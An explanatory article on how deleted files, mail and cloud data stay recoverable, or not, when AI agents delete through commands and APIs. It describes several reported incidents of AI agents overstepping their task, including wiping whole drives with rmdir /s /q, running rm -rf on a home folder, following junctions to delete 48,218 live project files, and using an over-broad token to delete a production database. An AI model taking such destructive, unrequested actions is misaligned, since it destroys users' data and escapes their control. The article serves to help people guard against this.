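# Trash, soft delete and retention when AI agents delete data through APIs and command lines

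## How deleted data stays recoverable, and which copies a command can skip

Deleting a file can mean moving it to a holding place or removing it outright. Dragging a file to the trash on a desktop computer moves it to a special folder, and a click or two brings it back. Typing `rm` and the file's name at a Mac or Linux command line removes it immediately, without moving it to the trash and usually without asking for confirmation. According to GNU's *rm*, the manual for the version on most Linux systems, `rm` prompts by default only for write-protected files, and adding `-f` turns off even that prompt. GNU also warns that the contents can usually still be recovered from the disk, because removing a file frees its space without wiping it. Recovering them takes special software and some luck.

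Dragging a file to the trash is a soft delete, in which the system marks the data as deleted or moves it, but keeps it restorable. Typing `rm` is a hard delete, which removes data without leaving a copy that its owner can restore. Purging data means destroying it after a soft delete, as when a user empties the trash, or destroying its old versions. The trash has many names, including Recycle Bin in Windows and Deleted Items in email programs. Many kinds of trash keep an item only for a set time, called the retention window.

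The expectation that deleted things can come back is about forty years old. Apple's Lisa, which went on sale in January 1983, had a wastebasket on its screen. Birss (1984), in *The Integrated Software and Hardware of the Apple Lisa*, explained that Lisa users could take back what they had thrown away, as office workers can. In the first version, according to the handbook *Apple Lisa*, they could retrieve only the last document or folder they had discarded. The Macintosh of January 1984 also had a trash, but a restart emptied it until System 7, in 1991, kept the contents until the user chose to clear them. Microsoft added the Recycle Bin in Windows 95, released in August 1995. When Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014) set out a common trash standard for Linux desktops, they treated the expectation as settled: "Users do not expect that anything they delete is permanently gone." They cited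 no survey, only the fact that every desktop people used had a trash.

### Agents, APIs and tokens

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands or calling software tools. Some agents work a screen with a pointer, as a person would. Many use the command line, a text interface where typed commands act directly on files or services. Others call an API, the interface through which one program asks another to act. Web pages use APIs too. When someone clicks a delete button, the page typically sends a call to the service. The page's designers chose that call, and they usually chose one that allows the deletion to be undone. An agent that writes its own calls can use any call the service accepts.

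The service accepts a call if it comes with a valid token, a secret string that lets a program act on an account. Each token has a scope, the set of actions it permits. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosts applications and databases, gives a real example of a call that deletes a storage volume. The call consists of the address of Railway's API, a token, and the instruction `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier. It has no confirmation step like the "Are you sure?" of a dialog box.

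Railway issues tokens with different scopes. The broadest covers everything in an account, while narrower ones cover a single workspace, a single project, or one environment within a project, such as the test copy of an application. Outside applications can also ask the user for individual permissions. The token in Abdelwahab's example had the broadest scope, far more than the work required. An agent had come across it on a computer belonging to a customer, PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The call deleted PocketOS's production database, which the company later got back, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

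### The layers that can hold a copy

Deleted data can survive in several layers, which different people build for different purposes. Some layers replace permanent deletion with a reversible step, such as moving the data to trash, while others hold copies made before the deletion.

| Layer | Who builds it | When the copy comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop trash | The maker of the operating system or desktop | At the deletion, when a program moves the file instead of removing it |
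| An application's own trash | The application's developer | At the deletion, inside the application |
| An online service's trash | The company that runs the service | At the deletion, on the company's servers |
| Version history: earlier states of a file or object | The company that runs the service | Earlier, as people save changes |
| Snapshot: a copy of a database or disk as it stood at one moment | The cloud provider supplies the tool, and the customer often sets the schedule | Earlier, at the chosen moment |
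| Backup: a copy kept for recovery | The customer, or a provider on the customer's instructions | Earlier, on a schedule |
| Provider's internal backups | The provider, against its own disasters | Earlier, on the provider's schedule |

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a service refuse to delete something until someone turns the setting off, but it doesn't make a copy.

The desktop trash is a convention that programs follow, and the file system plays no part in it. Under the standard that Ramendik and colleagues wrote, one part of a trash directory holds the files and the other holds a small record of each file's original location and deletion time. A program that trashes a file writes the record first and then moves the file in, and restoring reverses the move. If the program that receives a delete request ignores the convention, the trash will not contain a copy.

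Windows also lets programmers choose whether a deletion can be undone. According to Microsoft's *SHFileOperationW function (shellapi.h)*, this function deletes files permanently unless the programmer sets a flag that allows undo, and Microsoft recommends `DeleteFile` for ensuring that a file doesn't go to the Recycle Bin. Windows Vista introduced a replacement with the same flag, which preserves undo information only "if possible", according to Microsoft's *IFileOperation::SetOperationFlags method (shobjidl_core.h)*. On a Mac, programmers choose between two functions. Apple's *trashItem(at:resultingItemURL:)* moves an item to the trash, and Apple's *removeItem(at:)* removes it, along with all its contents if it is a folder.

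A typed command doesn't always skip the trash. Ramendik and colleagues intended their standard for command-line tools too, and files deleted by a tool that follows it appear in the desktop's trash window. `rm` doesn't follow it. Kevin Elliott, an Apple support engineer, advises programmers in Elliott (2026), *Trash support*, to try moving a file to the trash but be ready for the move to fail, because file permissions or security software can block it in ways that no advance check will catch. He says the typical fallback is to ask the user and then delete immediately. That works less well when an agent runs a script at night and nobody is there to answer.

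An application can keep its own trash. Elliott's example is the "Recently Deleted" album in Apple's Photos, which holds pictures that someone deletes in Photos. A command that removes the picture files from the disk bypasses the application, so they never reach the album.

Online services have the same problem. In Microsoft's SharePoint, which companies use to store and share documents, an item that a user deletes in the browser stays restorable for up to 93 days, according to Microsoft's *SharePoint data deletion*. An agent or other program that calls the API can choose between two operations. "Recycle" does what the browser's Delete button does, while "delete" purges the item at once without putting it in either of SharePoint's two recycle bins. Google Drive's API also has separate trash and delete operations, and Google describes only trashed items as restorable.

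How well a recovery feature protects data depends more on where it is implemented than on what it is called. Until April 2026, Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the web dashboard but no time to undo one made through the API, because the delay was built into the dashboard and API calls did not go through it. Railway has since moved the delay into the API, Abdelwahab reports, so it now covers both routes. Google Cloud's storage service also has its protection at that lower level, so it covers deletions made by a click, a command or an API call. By default, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, the service keeps a deleted or overwritten object for seven days, and nobody can permanently delete it during that time.

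Copies made before a deletion do not depend on how the deletion was made, so they are the natural second safeguard. However, they can be out of date, since a snapshot from midnight lacks everything people wrote after midnight. They can also be deleted with the original. Many services attach versions, snapshots or backups to the original item, and a cascading delete, which removes an item and everything attached to it, can remove them too. Railway's old API route cascaded in this way, and a volume's backups disappeared from the customer's view together with the volume. A copy under a separate account that the agent's token cannot open is not attached to the original, so a cascading delete does not remove it.

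Providers also keep copies for their own purposes. Railway maintains off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any backups. Google Cloud describes deletion in stages: a recovery period of up to 30 days for some services and requests, then removal from the working systems, generally about two months after the request, and finally the expiry of old backups within about six months. The six months limits how long Google may hold data that a customer wanted gone, and doesn't promise that the customer can recover it during that time. The backups exist for events such as the loss of a data centre, and they combine many customers' data in large snapshots. Google may also destroy the encryption key for the deleted data before the backup expires, which makes the copy unreadable.

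### Three questions about any deletion

Deleted data can be restored if at least one copy survives the delete call, is still within its retention window, and can be reached by someone willing to help. The same copy must meet all three conditions, so the data cannot be recovered if the only copies were one in the user's own trash that expired last week and one in a backup that the provider will not open.

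Suppose an agent tidying a company's Google Drive moves a file of contracts to the trash on 1 June. Google keeps trashed items for 30 days, in this case until 1 July. If the owner notices on 13 June that the contracts are missing, the file is still in the trash, and the owner has 18 days left to restore it.

If nobody notices the deletion until 11 July, day 40, the file will have left the trash ten days earlier. The user can no longer restore it from there, but according to Google's *Recover deleted files and folders for Drive users*, a company's administrator can restore files for 25 days after they leave the trash, in this case until about 26 July, day 55. The administrator cannot restore a single file, only everything the user lost in a chosen range of dates. The data may take several days to reappear, and the owner must then share the file again with colleagues. Someone with a private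 account has no administrator to ask, and Google tells users in general only that they "may be able to" recover files that have left the trash.

If the agent instead used the API's permanent delete on 1 June, the trash holds nothing on day 12 or day 40. Google describes the administrator's restore for files that a user emptied from the trash or that expired there, and doesn't say whether it covers a file that never entered the trash. If it does, the 25 days start on 1 June and end on 26 June. An owner who notices on day 12 has lost the easy recovery from the trash but can still ask the administrator, with 13 days left. An owner who notices on day 40 is about two weeks too late and very possibly can't recover the file at all, unless there is a backup elsewhere or the company's retention rules happened to preserve a copy.

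A company that relies on the administrator's recovery window should first test it on a file it doesn't need. The test takes a few minutes and settles a question the documentation doesn't cover.

Deleting data and restoring it often take different permissions. An agent with a token can delete a file, and the agent's owner may then need an administrator or the provider's support staff to get it back. Microsoft, for example, keeps SharePoint backups for 14 days beyond the actual deletion, but an administrator has to ask support to restore from them. According to Microsoft's *Restore deleted items from the site collection recycle bin*, support can restore only whole site collections, meaning a site together with all its subsites, so getting one folder back may mean restoring the entire collection.

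One deletion can also put a file in more than one trash. According to Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions*, moving a synchronised Drive file to the computer's trash also moves it to Drive's online trash. The online copy then has its own 30-day recovery period, whatever happens to the copy on the computer.

In most of these systems, the recovery window is a maximum. If an agent moves files to the Drive trash and empties it the same day, the owner loses the 30 days to restore them and the administrator's 25 days begin immediately. SharePoint's second recycle bin purges its oldest items when new ones push it over its storage quota, so an agent that deletes a lot of material can shorten the time that other people's earlier deletions stay recoverable. Companies also change their windows. Drive used to keep trashed files until the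 user emptied the trash, but on 13 October 2020 it began deleting them automatically after 30 days, to match Gmail (Google, 2020).

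## Checking what happens to files deleted on a personal computer

A file reaches the desktop trash only if the program deleting it puts it there. File Explorer on Windows, the Finder on a Mac, and file managers on Linux do this by default. But agents rarely use file managers. Most run commands, and the standard deletion commands on these systems don't use the trash.

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, offers both routes in one window. When someone deletes a file from the file list, the editor moves it to the system's trash. A deletion command typed in the terminal, a panel for entering commands, removes the file for good. The coding programs Cursor and Google's Antigravity are both built on Visual Studio Code, and their agents do much of their work in the terminal.

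Deleting a file in a file manager doesn't always send it to the trash. In File Explorer, holding Shift while pressing Delete skips the Recycle Bin, and deleting from a network drive usually does too. An agent that uses the graphical interface can run into either case. Some systems also empty the trash automatically. Storage Sense, a Windows feature that frees disk space, can clear items that have been in the bin for more than 30 days, and the Finder has a similar option.

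### What the common commands do

| Command or call | Where it runs | What it removes | When it asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | macOS and Linux | Files, or whole folders with `-r` | For write-protected files, unless `-f` is present |
| `rmdir` | macOS and Linux | Empty folders only | Never, but it fails if the folder contains anything |
| `rmdir /s` | Windows Command Prompt | A folder and everything in it | Always, unless `/q` is present |
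| `del` | Windows Command Prompt | Files | Before deleting everything in a folder, unless `/q` is present |
| `Remove-Item` | PowerShell, Microsoft's newer command line | Files, or whole folders with `-Recurse` | For a folder with contents, if `-Recurse` is missing |
| `os.remove` and `shutil.rmtree` | Python programs | A file and a whole folder, respectively | Never |
| `fs.rm` | JavaScript programs running in Node.js | Files, or whole folders with the `recursive` option | Never |

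Microsoft warns on its reference page for `del` that users can't retrieve files they delete with the command. `Remove-Item` has no option to send files to the Recycle Bin. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one developer describes building a tool that blocks `rmdir /s /q` and the forced form of `Remove-Item` because neither sends files to the Recycle Bin.

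The questions in the last column protect people more than they protect agents. For example, GNU `rm` prompts for confirmation before deleting a write-protected file only when it runs in an interactive terminal. Agents often run commands without one, in which case `rm` skips the prompt.

Agents also write short programs to delete files, especially when there are many to sort through. Programs in most languages can move files to the trash. Java has had a `moveToTrash` call since 2017, and Python programmers can install an add-on called Send2Trash. But the agent has to choose this option, and an agent told to "delete the old files" can do so with the ordinary delete call, which bypasses the trash.

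A command's name isn't a safe guide to what it will do. On Linux, `rmdir` removes only empty folders. In the Windows Command Prompt, `rmdir /s` removes a folder and everything inside it. In PowerShell on Windows, `rmdir`, `del` and `rm` are all aliases for `Remove-Item`.

### The Antigravity case and the `/q` flag

In November 2025 Google's Antigravity agent emptied a user's D: drive with one of these commands. Google had launched Antigravity on 18 November for both hobbyists and professional developers. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who knew a little web programming. He wanted a program for rating his pictures and sorting them into folders by rating.

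The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files that the software can rebuild. According to How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025), it should have deleted a folder inside the project, such as `.vite`. Instead, it mishandled the path and ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which targets the whole drive. Tassos had Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without approval, so he had no chance to stop it.

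Tassos found the drive empty and asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete the files. It replied that he had not, and that its command for clearing the cache appeared to have targeted the top of the drive. The agent suggested ways to recover the data. Tassos tried Recuva, a program that searches a disk for deleted files, but it could not recover most of his lost media. He had most of the files on another drive. Google told The Register that it was investigating. Tassos also published a video of the Antigravity console, so this loss is better documented than most.

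How-To Geek was right that the `/q` flag stopped the system from asking for confirmation, but wrong that it also bypassed the Recycle Bin. `rmdir` never uses the Recycle Bin, with or without `/q`. Typing `rmdir /?` in the Windows Command Prompt prints Microsoft's description of the command without deleting anything. `/s` removes a folder and its contents, and `/q` ("quiet mode") suppresses the confirmation question that `/s` would otherwise trigger. The description doesn't mention the Recycle Bin. Without `/q`, Windows would have asked "Are you sure (Y/N)?", and answering yes would have permanently deleted the same files.

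A rule that stops an agent from using `/q` restores the confirmation prompt, but deleted files still don't go to the Recycle Bin. An agent in Turbo mode may also be able to answer the prompt itself.

A command that deletes everything on a drive can also permanently delete files already in the trash. Windows keeps each drive's Recycle Bin on that drive, in a hidden top-level folder called `$Recycle.Bin`. On macOS and Linux, the main trash is inside the user's home folder, so an `rm` command with the wrong path may delete it too.

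### How a small clean-up reaches a whole drive

Other users have reported losing the contents of a drive after asking an agent to tidy up a few folders. According to *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user told Antigravity on 21 July 2026 to delete the session's working folders and start again. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q \`. A lone backslash means the top of the current drive, in this case C:, so the command deleted personal files and enough of Windows that the user had to reinstall it. The agent then correctly explained that the Recycle Bin was empty because the command prompt had deleted the files directly.

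That user at first blamed Antigravity for running commands without supervision, but later wrote that it had frequently asked for permission and that people naturally keep clicking "approve" after a long run without trouble. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear from the thread whether anyone approved the destructive command.

Some of these accidents come from mishandled quotation marks. A Windows path that contains a space needs quotation marks around it, or the system reads it as two paths. PowerShell doesn't accept `rmdir` with `/s` and `/q`, so an agent working in PowerShell may pass the command to the older Command Prompt, which treats quotation marks differently. Gizmochina's *single character in ai generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) describes a script that OpenAI's Codex agent wrote to remove some temporary Python folders. The script put a backslash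 before the quotation marks, which in many programming languages marks them as part of the text. The Command Prompt doesn't follow that convention, and a stray backslash can become part of the path. By the developer's account, the script deleted the contents of an F: drive, including project files.

Reviewing each command is a weak defence against this sort of mistake. In the Cursor thread about `rmdir`, the developer with the blocking tool points out that the command looks fine until Windows works out the path, which nobody does in their head mid-task. Using only PowerShell's own command avoids the handover between two programs, but the path can still be wrong. In *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, a user reports that a `Remove-Item` command meant for one nested folder emptied an F: drive without any prompt.

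According to *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a copy of a Mac user's Reddit post, the user asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to clean up the packages in an old project, and Claude ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are folders in the project, but `~/` is shorthand for the user's home folder, which includes the desktop, documents and stored passwords. By default, GNU's `rm` does not delete the top of the file system, but it has no such protection for a home folder.

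These are users' own accounts, and in several the agent that made the mistake also diagnosed it. An agent can be wrong about its own errors, so the exact cause of each loss is less certain than what the commands do, which anyone can test.

### Junctions, and how deleting a copy can delete the original

Working on a copy protects the original files only if the copy contains no links back to them. In September 2026 a developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds through such links (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the project was software for analysing historical stock options data.

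According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its repairs in the copy, and leave the working files alone. Ten of the eleven repair tasks went without trouble. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that hold no files of their own and point to other folders. A junction looks like an ordinary folder in File Explorer and to most programs. Junctions save space because a test copy can include a large folder of data without duplicating it.

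Suppose `C:\mirror\data` is a junction that points to `C:\project\data`, and the real folder contains a file called `prices.csv`. Opening `C:\mirror\data` shows `prices.csv`, although the mirror holds no such file. There are two ways to delete the mirror:

- A script can remove the junction itself. The pointer disappears, and `C:\project\data` stays as it was.
- A script can open the junction as if it were a folder and delete whatever it finds inside. It asks Windows to delete `C:\mirror\data\prices.csv`, Windows follows the pointer, and the file that disappears is `C:\project\data\prices.csv`.

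According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script did the second. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer counts the other 48,218 as part of the live project. Every path in the script could have begun with the mirror's address, so a person checking that the script stayed inside the mirror might well have approved it.

The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. By the time the agent sent the developer, Craig, a message to stop and read because it had broken something, the script had finished.

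The script also deleted the project's history. The developer was using Git, a program that records each saved state of a project, normally in a hidden folder called `.git` inside the project itself, and the script reached that folder. InternetUA reports that Git's list of files survived, so Git could still show thousands of file names, but the stored contents were gone. Git can also send its history to another computer, but the developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

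Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the original Reddit post is no longer up. The mechanism is well known, though. According to Python's documentation, `shutil.rmtree` used to delete the contents of a junction before removing the junction itself, until version 3.8 changed this in 2019. If an agent writes its own deletion script, the script has to check whether each folder is a link before going into it. Symbolic links, which also point from one place to another, create the same danger on macOS and Linux. `rm -r` removes the symbolic links it finds inside a folder without following them, but a custom script may follow them.

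Many people have such links without knowing it. For example, pnpm, a common tool for installing JavaScript packages, routinely creates junctions on Windows.

### Synced folders

A synced folder is one that a program such as Dropbox, OneDrive or Google Drive keeps identical to a copy online. The program repeats each change to the folder, including deletions, online and on the user's other computers. Whether someone drags a file to the trash or an agent removes it with `rm`, the program detects that the file has left the folder and deletes the online copy. An accidental deletion on one computer can spread to all the others within seconds.

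However, the online deletion is normally a soft delete, so a command that leaves nothing on the disk can still leave a restorable copy online. The command can't delete that copy because it is on the service's computers, but an agent that also had a token for the account might be able to purge it.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, got his files back this way in November 2026. He had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, according to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), Claude told him that it had accidentally deleted the final version of his autumn 2026 syllabus and a set of 2023 notes covering a year of constitutional law lectures, and that the files could not be restored.

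Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026). The newspaper also reports that Claude suggested trying Dropbox, which seems to conflict with its statement that the files couldn't be restored. Claude may have meant that they were gone from the computer. An agent's statement that a file is lost isn't a reason to stop looking for it. The Antigravity user who lost a C: drive also recovered most of the files from the cloud, after first posting that decades of files were unrecoverable.

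Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude has not published which version of Claude he used or how it had access to his files. It is therefore unclear what command deleted them or whether the computer's trash held anything.

Baude was also lucky to learn of the loss in time. Dropbox keeps deleted files and old versions for a limited period, which in 2025 was 30 days for free and personal accounts, 180 days for professional accounts and smaller teams, and a year for the larger business plans. Baude knew within hours because Claude told him in its message. Without that message, he might not have opened the 2023 notes again until he next taught the course, and on a personal plan the recovery period could have ended long before then.

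A synced folder protects a file only if the service received a copy before the file was deleted. The service never receives a file that an agent creates and deletes while the laptop is offline, or one in a folder that the user has excluded from syncing. Some sync programs save disk space by leaving only a placeholder on the computer and downloading the file when someone opens it. If an agent deletes the placeholder, disk-recovery software has no file contents to recover, and the service's copy may be the only one.

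If an agent overwrites the text of a document instead of deleting the file, neither the desktop trash nor the online trash will contain the old text. The sync program also replaces the online copy with the new version. The old text can then be recovered only from version history, if the service keeps it for that type of file.

### A test with a dummy file

The following test takes about ten minutes and puts no real files at risk.

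1. Make a new folder on the same drive as the folder the agent will work in. If the real folder is synced, put the new one under the same sync service. Add a small text file and a subfolder with another text file in it, and wait until the sync program shows that it has uploaded both.
2. Give the agent access to the new folder only. Ask it to delete the file and the subfolder, and write down the exact commands it uses.
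3. Look for both in the computer's trash.
4. Sign in to the sync service's website and open its list of deleted files. Restore both files, open them to make sure the text is there, and note how long the service keeps deleted items.
5. Ask the agent to replace the text in one of the restored files. After the sync program has uploaded the change, see whether the service's version history offers the earlier text.
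6. Without the agent, check the real folder for links. On Windows, open the Command Prompt in that folder and type `dir /al /s`, which labels junctions as such and shows where they point. On macOS or Linux, `find . -type l` lists symbolic links.

If the folder contains a link to files elsewhere, a script could follow it and delete them, so those files need a backup too. Finding the dummy files in the computer's trash is only mildly reassuring, because the agent may use a different command next time. The online result is more dependable, because the sync program responds to a missing file the same way regardless of what removed it. If the files are in neither place, only a separate backup can be relied on to restore what an agent deletes from the real folder.

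## Checking what happens to deleted cloud files and email

An agent with a token for a Google or Microsoft account deletes files and messages on the company's servers, so they don't go to the computer's own trash. Whether they can be recovered depends on which API call the agent makes, and "delete" means different things at the two companies. In Google's APIs, deleting a Gmail message or a Drive file destroys it immediately, and a separate call moves it to the trash. In Microsoft Graph, the main API for OneDrive, SharePoint and Outlook mail, deleting a file sends it to the recycle bin, and a call named `permanentDelete` destroys it.

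According to Google's *Method*, the reference page for Gmail's `messages.delete`, the call deletes messages immediately and permanently, and programmers should prefer `messages.trash`. An agent that expects deletion to work the same way at Google as at Microsoft will permanently delete what it meant to put in the trash. An agent that makes the opposite mistake only leaves unwanted items in a recycle bin.

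Deleting a SharePoint document through Microsoft Graph puts it in the recycle bin, whereas the "delete" in SharePoint's own API purges it.

### What each call leaves behind

The table gives the default windows. Workspace is Google's service for companies and schools.

| Call | What survives | Who can restore it | Retention window | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail `messages.trash` | The message, in the trash | The user, then a Workspace administrator | 30 days, then 25 more | `gmail.modify` |
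| Gmail `messages.delete` or `batchDelete` | Nothing the user can see | A Workspace administrator | 25 days | Full mailbox |
| Drive `files.update`, with `trashed` set to true | The file, in the trash | The owner, then a Workspace administrator | 30 days, then 25 more | `drive` or `drive.file` |
| Drive `files.delete` | Nothing the user can see | Possibly a Workspace administrator | 25 days, if at all | `drive` or `drive.file` |
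| Drive `files.emptyTrash` | Nothing the user can see | A Workspace administrator | 25 days | `drive` |
| Graph delete, on a file | The file, in the recycle bin | The user | Up to 93 days on work accounts | `Files.ReadWrite` |
| Graph `permanentDelete`, on a file | Nothing in the recycle bin | Nobody, according to Microsoft | None | `Files.ReadWrite` |
| Graph delete, on a message | The message, in Deleted Items or one level deeper | The user | At least 14 days | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
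| Graph `permanentDelete`, on a message | The message, in a hidden folder | An administrator | Up to 14 days, or longer under a legal hold | `Mail.ReadWrite` |

The evidence that administrators have 25 days to restore what an agent deleted is stronger for email than for Drive. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* says administrators can restore mail "permanently deleted within the past 25 days", which on a plain reading includes mail that an agent deleted through the API. Administrators can't restore drafts, deleted labels or messages deleted from the spam folder.

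For files, Microsoft states flatly that nobody can restore an item after `permanentDelete`. The only remaining hope is SharePoint's 14-day backups.

The ordinary delete call for Outlook messages is the least certain entry in the table because Microsoft's documentation doesn't name the folder where the message ends up. It could be Deleted Items or the recovery area behind it, which many users have never opened. Exchange Web Services, the older API that Graph is replacing, made programmers choose between moving an item to Deleted Items, a soft delete and a hard delete. When Microsoft (2025) announced `permanentDelete` for messages, events and contacts, a reader asked whether Graph would get soft delete too. To be certain where a message goes, a programmer can use Graph's `move` call with Deleted Items as the destination.

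### Which scopes allow permanent deletion

Gmail's `gmail.modify` scope lets a program read, compose and send messages and move them to the trash, but not bypass the trash to delete them immediately and permanently. That requires the full-mailbox scope, which Google asks programmers to request only if they need permanent deletion, because narrower scopes cover everything else. Google accepts either scope for `messages.trash`.

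When a program requests the full-mailbox scope, users can see the words "permanently delete all your email from Gmail" in the description. A token with that scope can skip the trash regardless of the agent's instructions.

Drafts are an exception, because Gmail has a separate call that permanently deletes them, and the `gmail.modify` scope is enough to use it. Administrators can't restore drafts either, so an agent with this safer scope can still lose an unfinished email for good.

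Google Drive accepts the same scopes for trashing a file and for permanently deleting it. The `drive` scope covers every file in the account, and `drive.file` covers only files that the user created or opened with that program. What a program can do to a file depends more on the user's role. Only the owner can trash a file in a personal Drive, and permanently deleting a file from a shared drive requires the organizer role on its parent folder. Programs can check the `canTrash` and `canDelete` fields to find out whether the current user may trash or permanently delete a file.

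Microsoft doesn't require a separate permission for permanent deletion either. For files, `permanentDelete` requires at least `Files.ReadWrite`, which a program also needs to save an edited document. For messages, it requires at least `Mail.ReadWrite`, which a program also needs to mark an email as read. Scopes therefore protect against permanent deletion in Gmail but provide little protection in Drive, OneDrive or Outlook.

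### Calls that delete many things at once

Gmail's `batchDelete` permanently deletes every message on a list of identifiers. The list can hold up to 1,000, according to Muhammad's *Gmail API batchDelete*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email tools to programmers. The reply is empty, and Google doesn't guarantee that the messages existed. An agent gets the same reply whether it has deleted 500 messages or none, so its own list of identifiers may be the only record of what it deleted. The reversible equivalent is `batchModify`, which can add the trash label to 1,000 messages at once and needs only the `gmail.modify` permission.

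Drive's `emptyTrash` permanently deletes everything in the user's trash, including files that the user put there last week and may still want. The caller can't limit it to a list of files. An agent told to make room has a reason to call it, because Google warns that moving files to the trash is generally not enough once an account has reached its item limit. Microsoft has tested a similar call for apps that store their files in SharePoint containers. It permanently deletes items already in the container's recycle bin, according to Microsoft's *Delete recycle bin items*.

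When a program calls `files.delete` on a Drive folder, Google also permanently deletes everything inside it that the user owns. If a project folder contains 30 of the user's files and 10 that belong to colleagues, one call deletes the 30, and the colleagues keep their 10, but no longer in that folder. Trashing the folder instead moves its contents to the trash with it, and the user can restore them. Graph's `permanentDelete` can also delete mail folders and calendars, along with their contents.

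Some calls delete a file's old versions but leave the file in place. Drive's `revisions.delete` permanently removes one earlier version of an uploaded file such as a PDF or a photograph. It doesn't work on Google Docs or Sheets, or on a file's only remaining version. SharePoint's own API can delete all of a document's earlier versions in one call. An agent can lose a document's old text by overwriting it and then deleting the version history, which held the only remaining copy.

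An administrator can start with the audit log to find out what happened to a Drive file. Google records who emptied a trash and when, and lists "Google System" as the user if the files expired after 30 days. An agent with a user's token acts as that user, so the user's name in the log doesn't prove that a person emptied the trash.

### A permanently deleted Exchange message

Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations. A message there normally passes through several stages before it disappears, as Microsoft's *Explain retention in Exchange Online* sets out:

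1. The user deletes the message, and it moves to Deleted Items.
2. The user deletes it again from there, and it moves to Deletions, a subfolder of a hidden folder called Recoverable Items. Pressing Shift+Delete in the inbox sends a message straight to this stage. Outlook's "Recover Deleted Items" command lists what is in Deletions.
3. The user purges it from that list, and it moves to Purges, another subfolder of Recoverable Items.

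`permanentDelete` sends a message directly to Purges. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* describes deleting an old email this way. Graph didn't ask for confirmation or report success, so checking that anything had happened required counting the items in Purges. A mailbox inspection tool then showed the message there.

Outlook cannot show the message because its recovery command reads only Deletions, and Purges lies outside the folder tree that email programs display. michev.info's *Can you delete mailbox items on hold via the Graph API?* reports that Graph's list of mail folders also left out Purges, even with hidden folders included. But a request that named the separate root folder for recoverable items did find Purges, and the messages in it could then be read. A technically minded user may therefore be able to see the message through the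 API.

The sources disagree about how long a message stays in Purges. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Exchange's maintenance program should remove the message the next time it processes the mailbox, unless the mailbox is on hold. Microsoft states in *Recover deleted messages in a user's mailbox in Exchange Online* that administrators can recover purged messages until the normal retention period ends, if the single item recovery feature was already on. Exchange Online turns it on by default for new mailboxes. Microsoft's account is probably right for a mailbox with default settings, but it is safest to ask the administrator on the same day. Microsoft estimates that the recovery procedure takes 15 to 30 minutes.

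Exchange Online normally keeps recoverable deleted items for 14 days, which administrators can extend to 30 or shorten. Indiana University cut the period to a week in 2021, as it announced in *Exchange Online recoverable deleted items retention reduced to 7 days*. According to the University of Delaware's *Exchange Online*, the university clears messages from Deleted Items after 30 days and lets users recover them for another 14. Users of the same program can therefore have a week or about six weeks to recover a deleted message, depending on their organization's settings.

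A legal hold is an instruction to keep a mailbox's contents, usually because of a lawsuit or an investigation. Under a hold, a permanently deleted message stays in Purges until the hold ends, which may be years later. In the michev.info test, the service blocked an attempt to delete a held message from Purges through Graph. According to Microsoft, when someone edits a message under a hold, Exchange also keeps the original in a third hidden subfolder called Versions.

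A hold can make it harder to permanently delete a message. When confidential data has reached the wrong mailbox, Microsoft tells administrators to block access to the mailbox, turn off single item recovery, stop the maintenance program and temporarily lift the hold before deleting the message.

A hold keeps deleted messages but may not keep the folders they were in. Microsoft warns that if someone presses Shift+Delete on a folder they created, the folder is lost even under a hold, although its messages move to the Deletions folder. Google's counterpart is Vault, which companies use to retain data for legal purposes. Vault users can search for a held message and export it, but they cannot put it back in the mailbox directly.

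### Reported exceptions

OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, normally keeps deleted pages in a "deleted notes" area. In *MS Graph*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Sharma (2022) reported that deleting a page through Graph skips that area and removes the page permanently. Another forum member reproduced the problem and observed that the documentation didn't clearly mention it. An agent therefore can't assume that Graph's ordinary delete, which is the safe call for files, is safe for everything.

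Belizón (2025), in *Graph API permanentDelete sends files to the SharePoint recycle bin*, described the opposite fault. Belizón's company had sent about 300,000 `permanentDelete` calls, and around 20 of the files ended up in a recycle bin. A Microsoft employee tested the call and found nothing in either bin, but Belizón objected that a single request would never reproduce a fault that appears about once in 15,000. Checking the recycle bin after a permanent deletion is still worthwhile, though at this rate the file will almost never be there.

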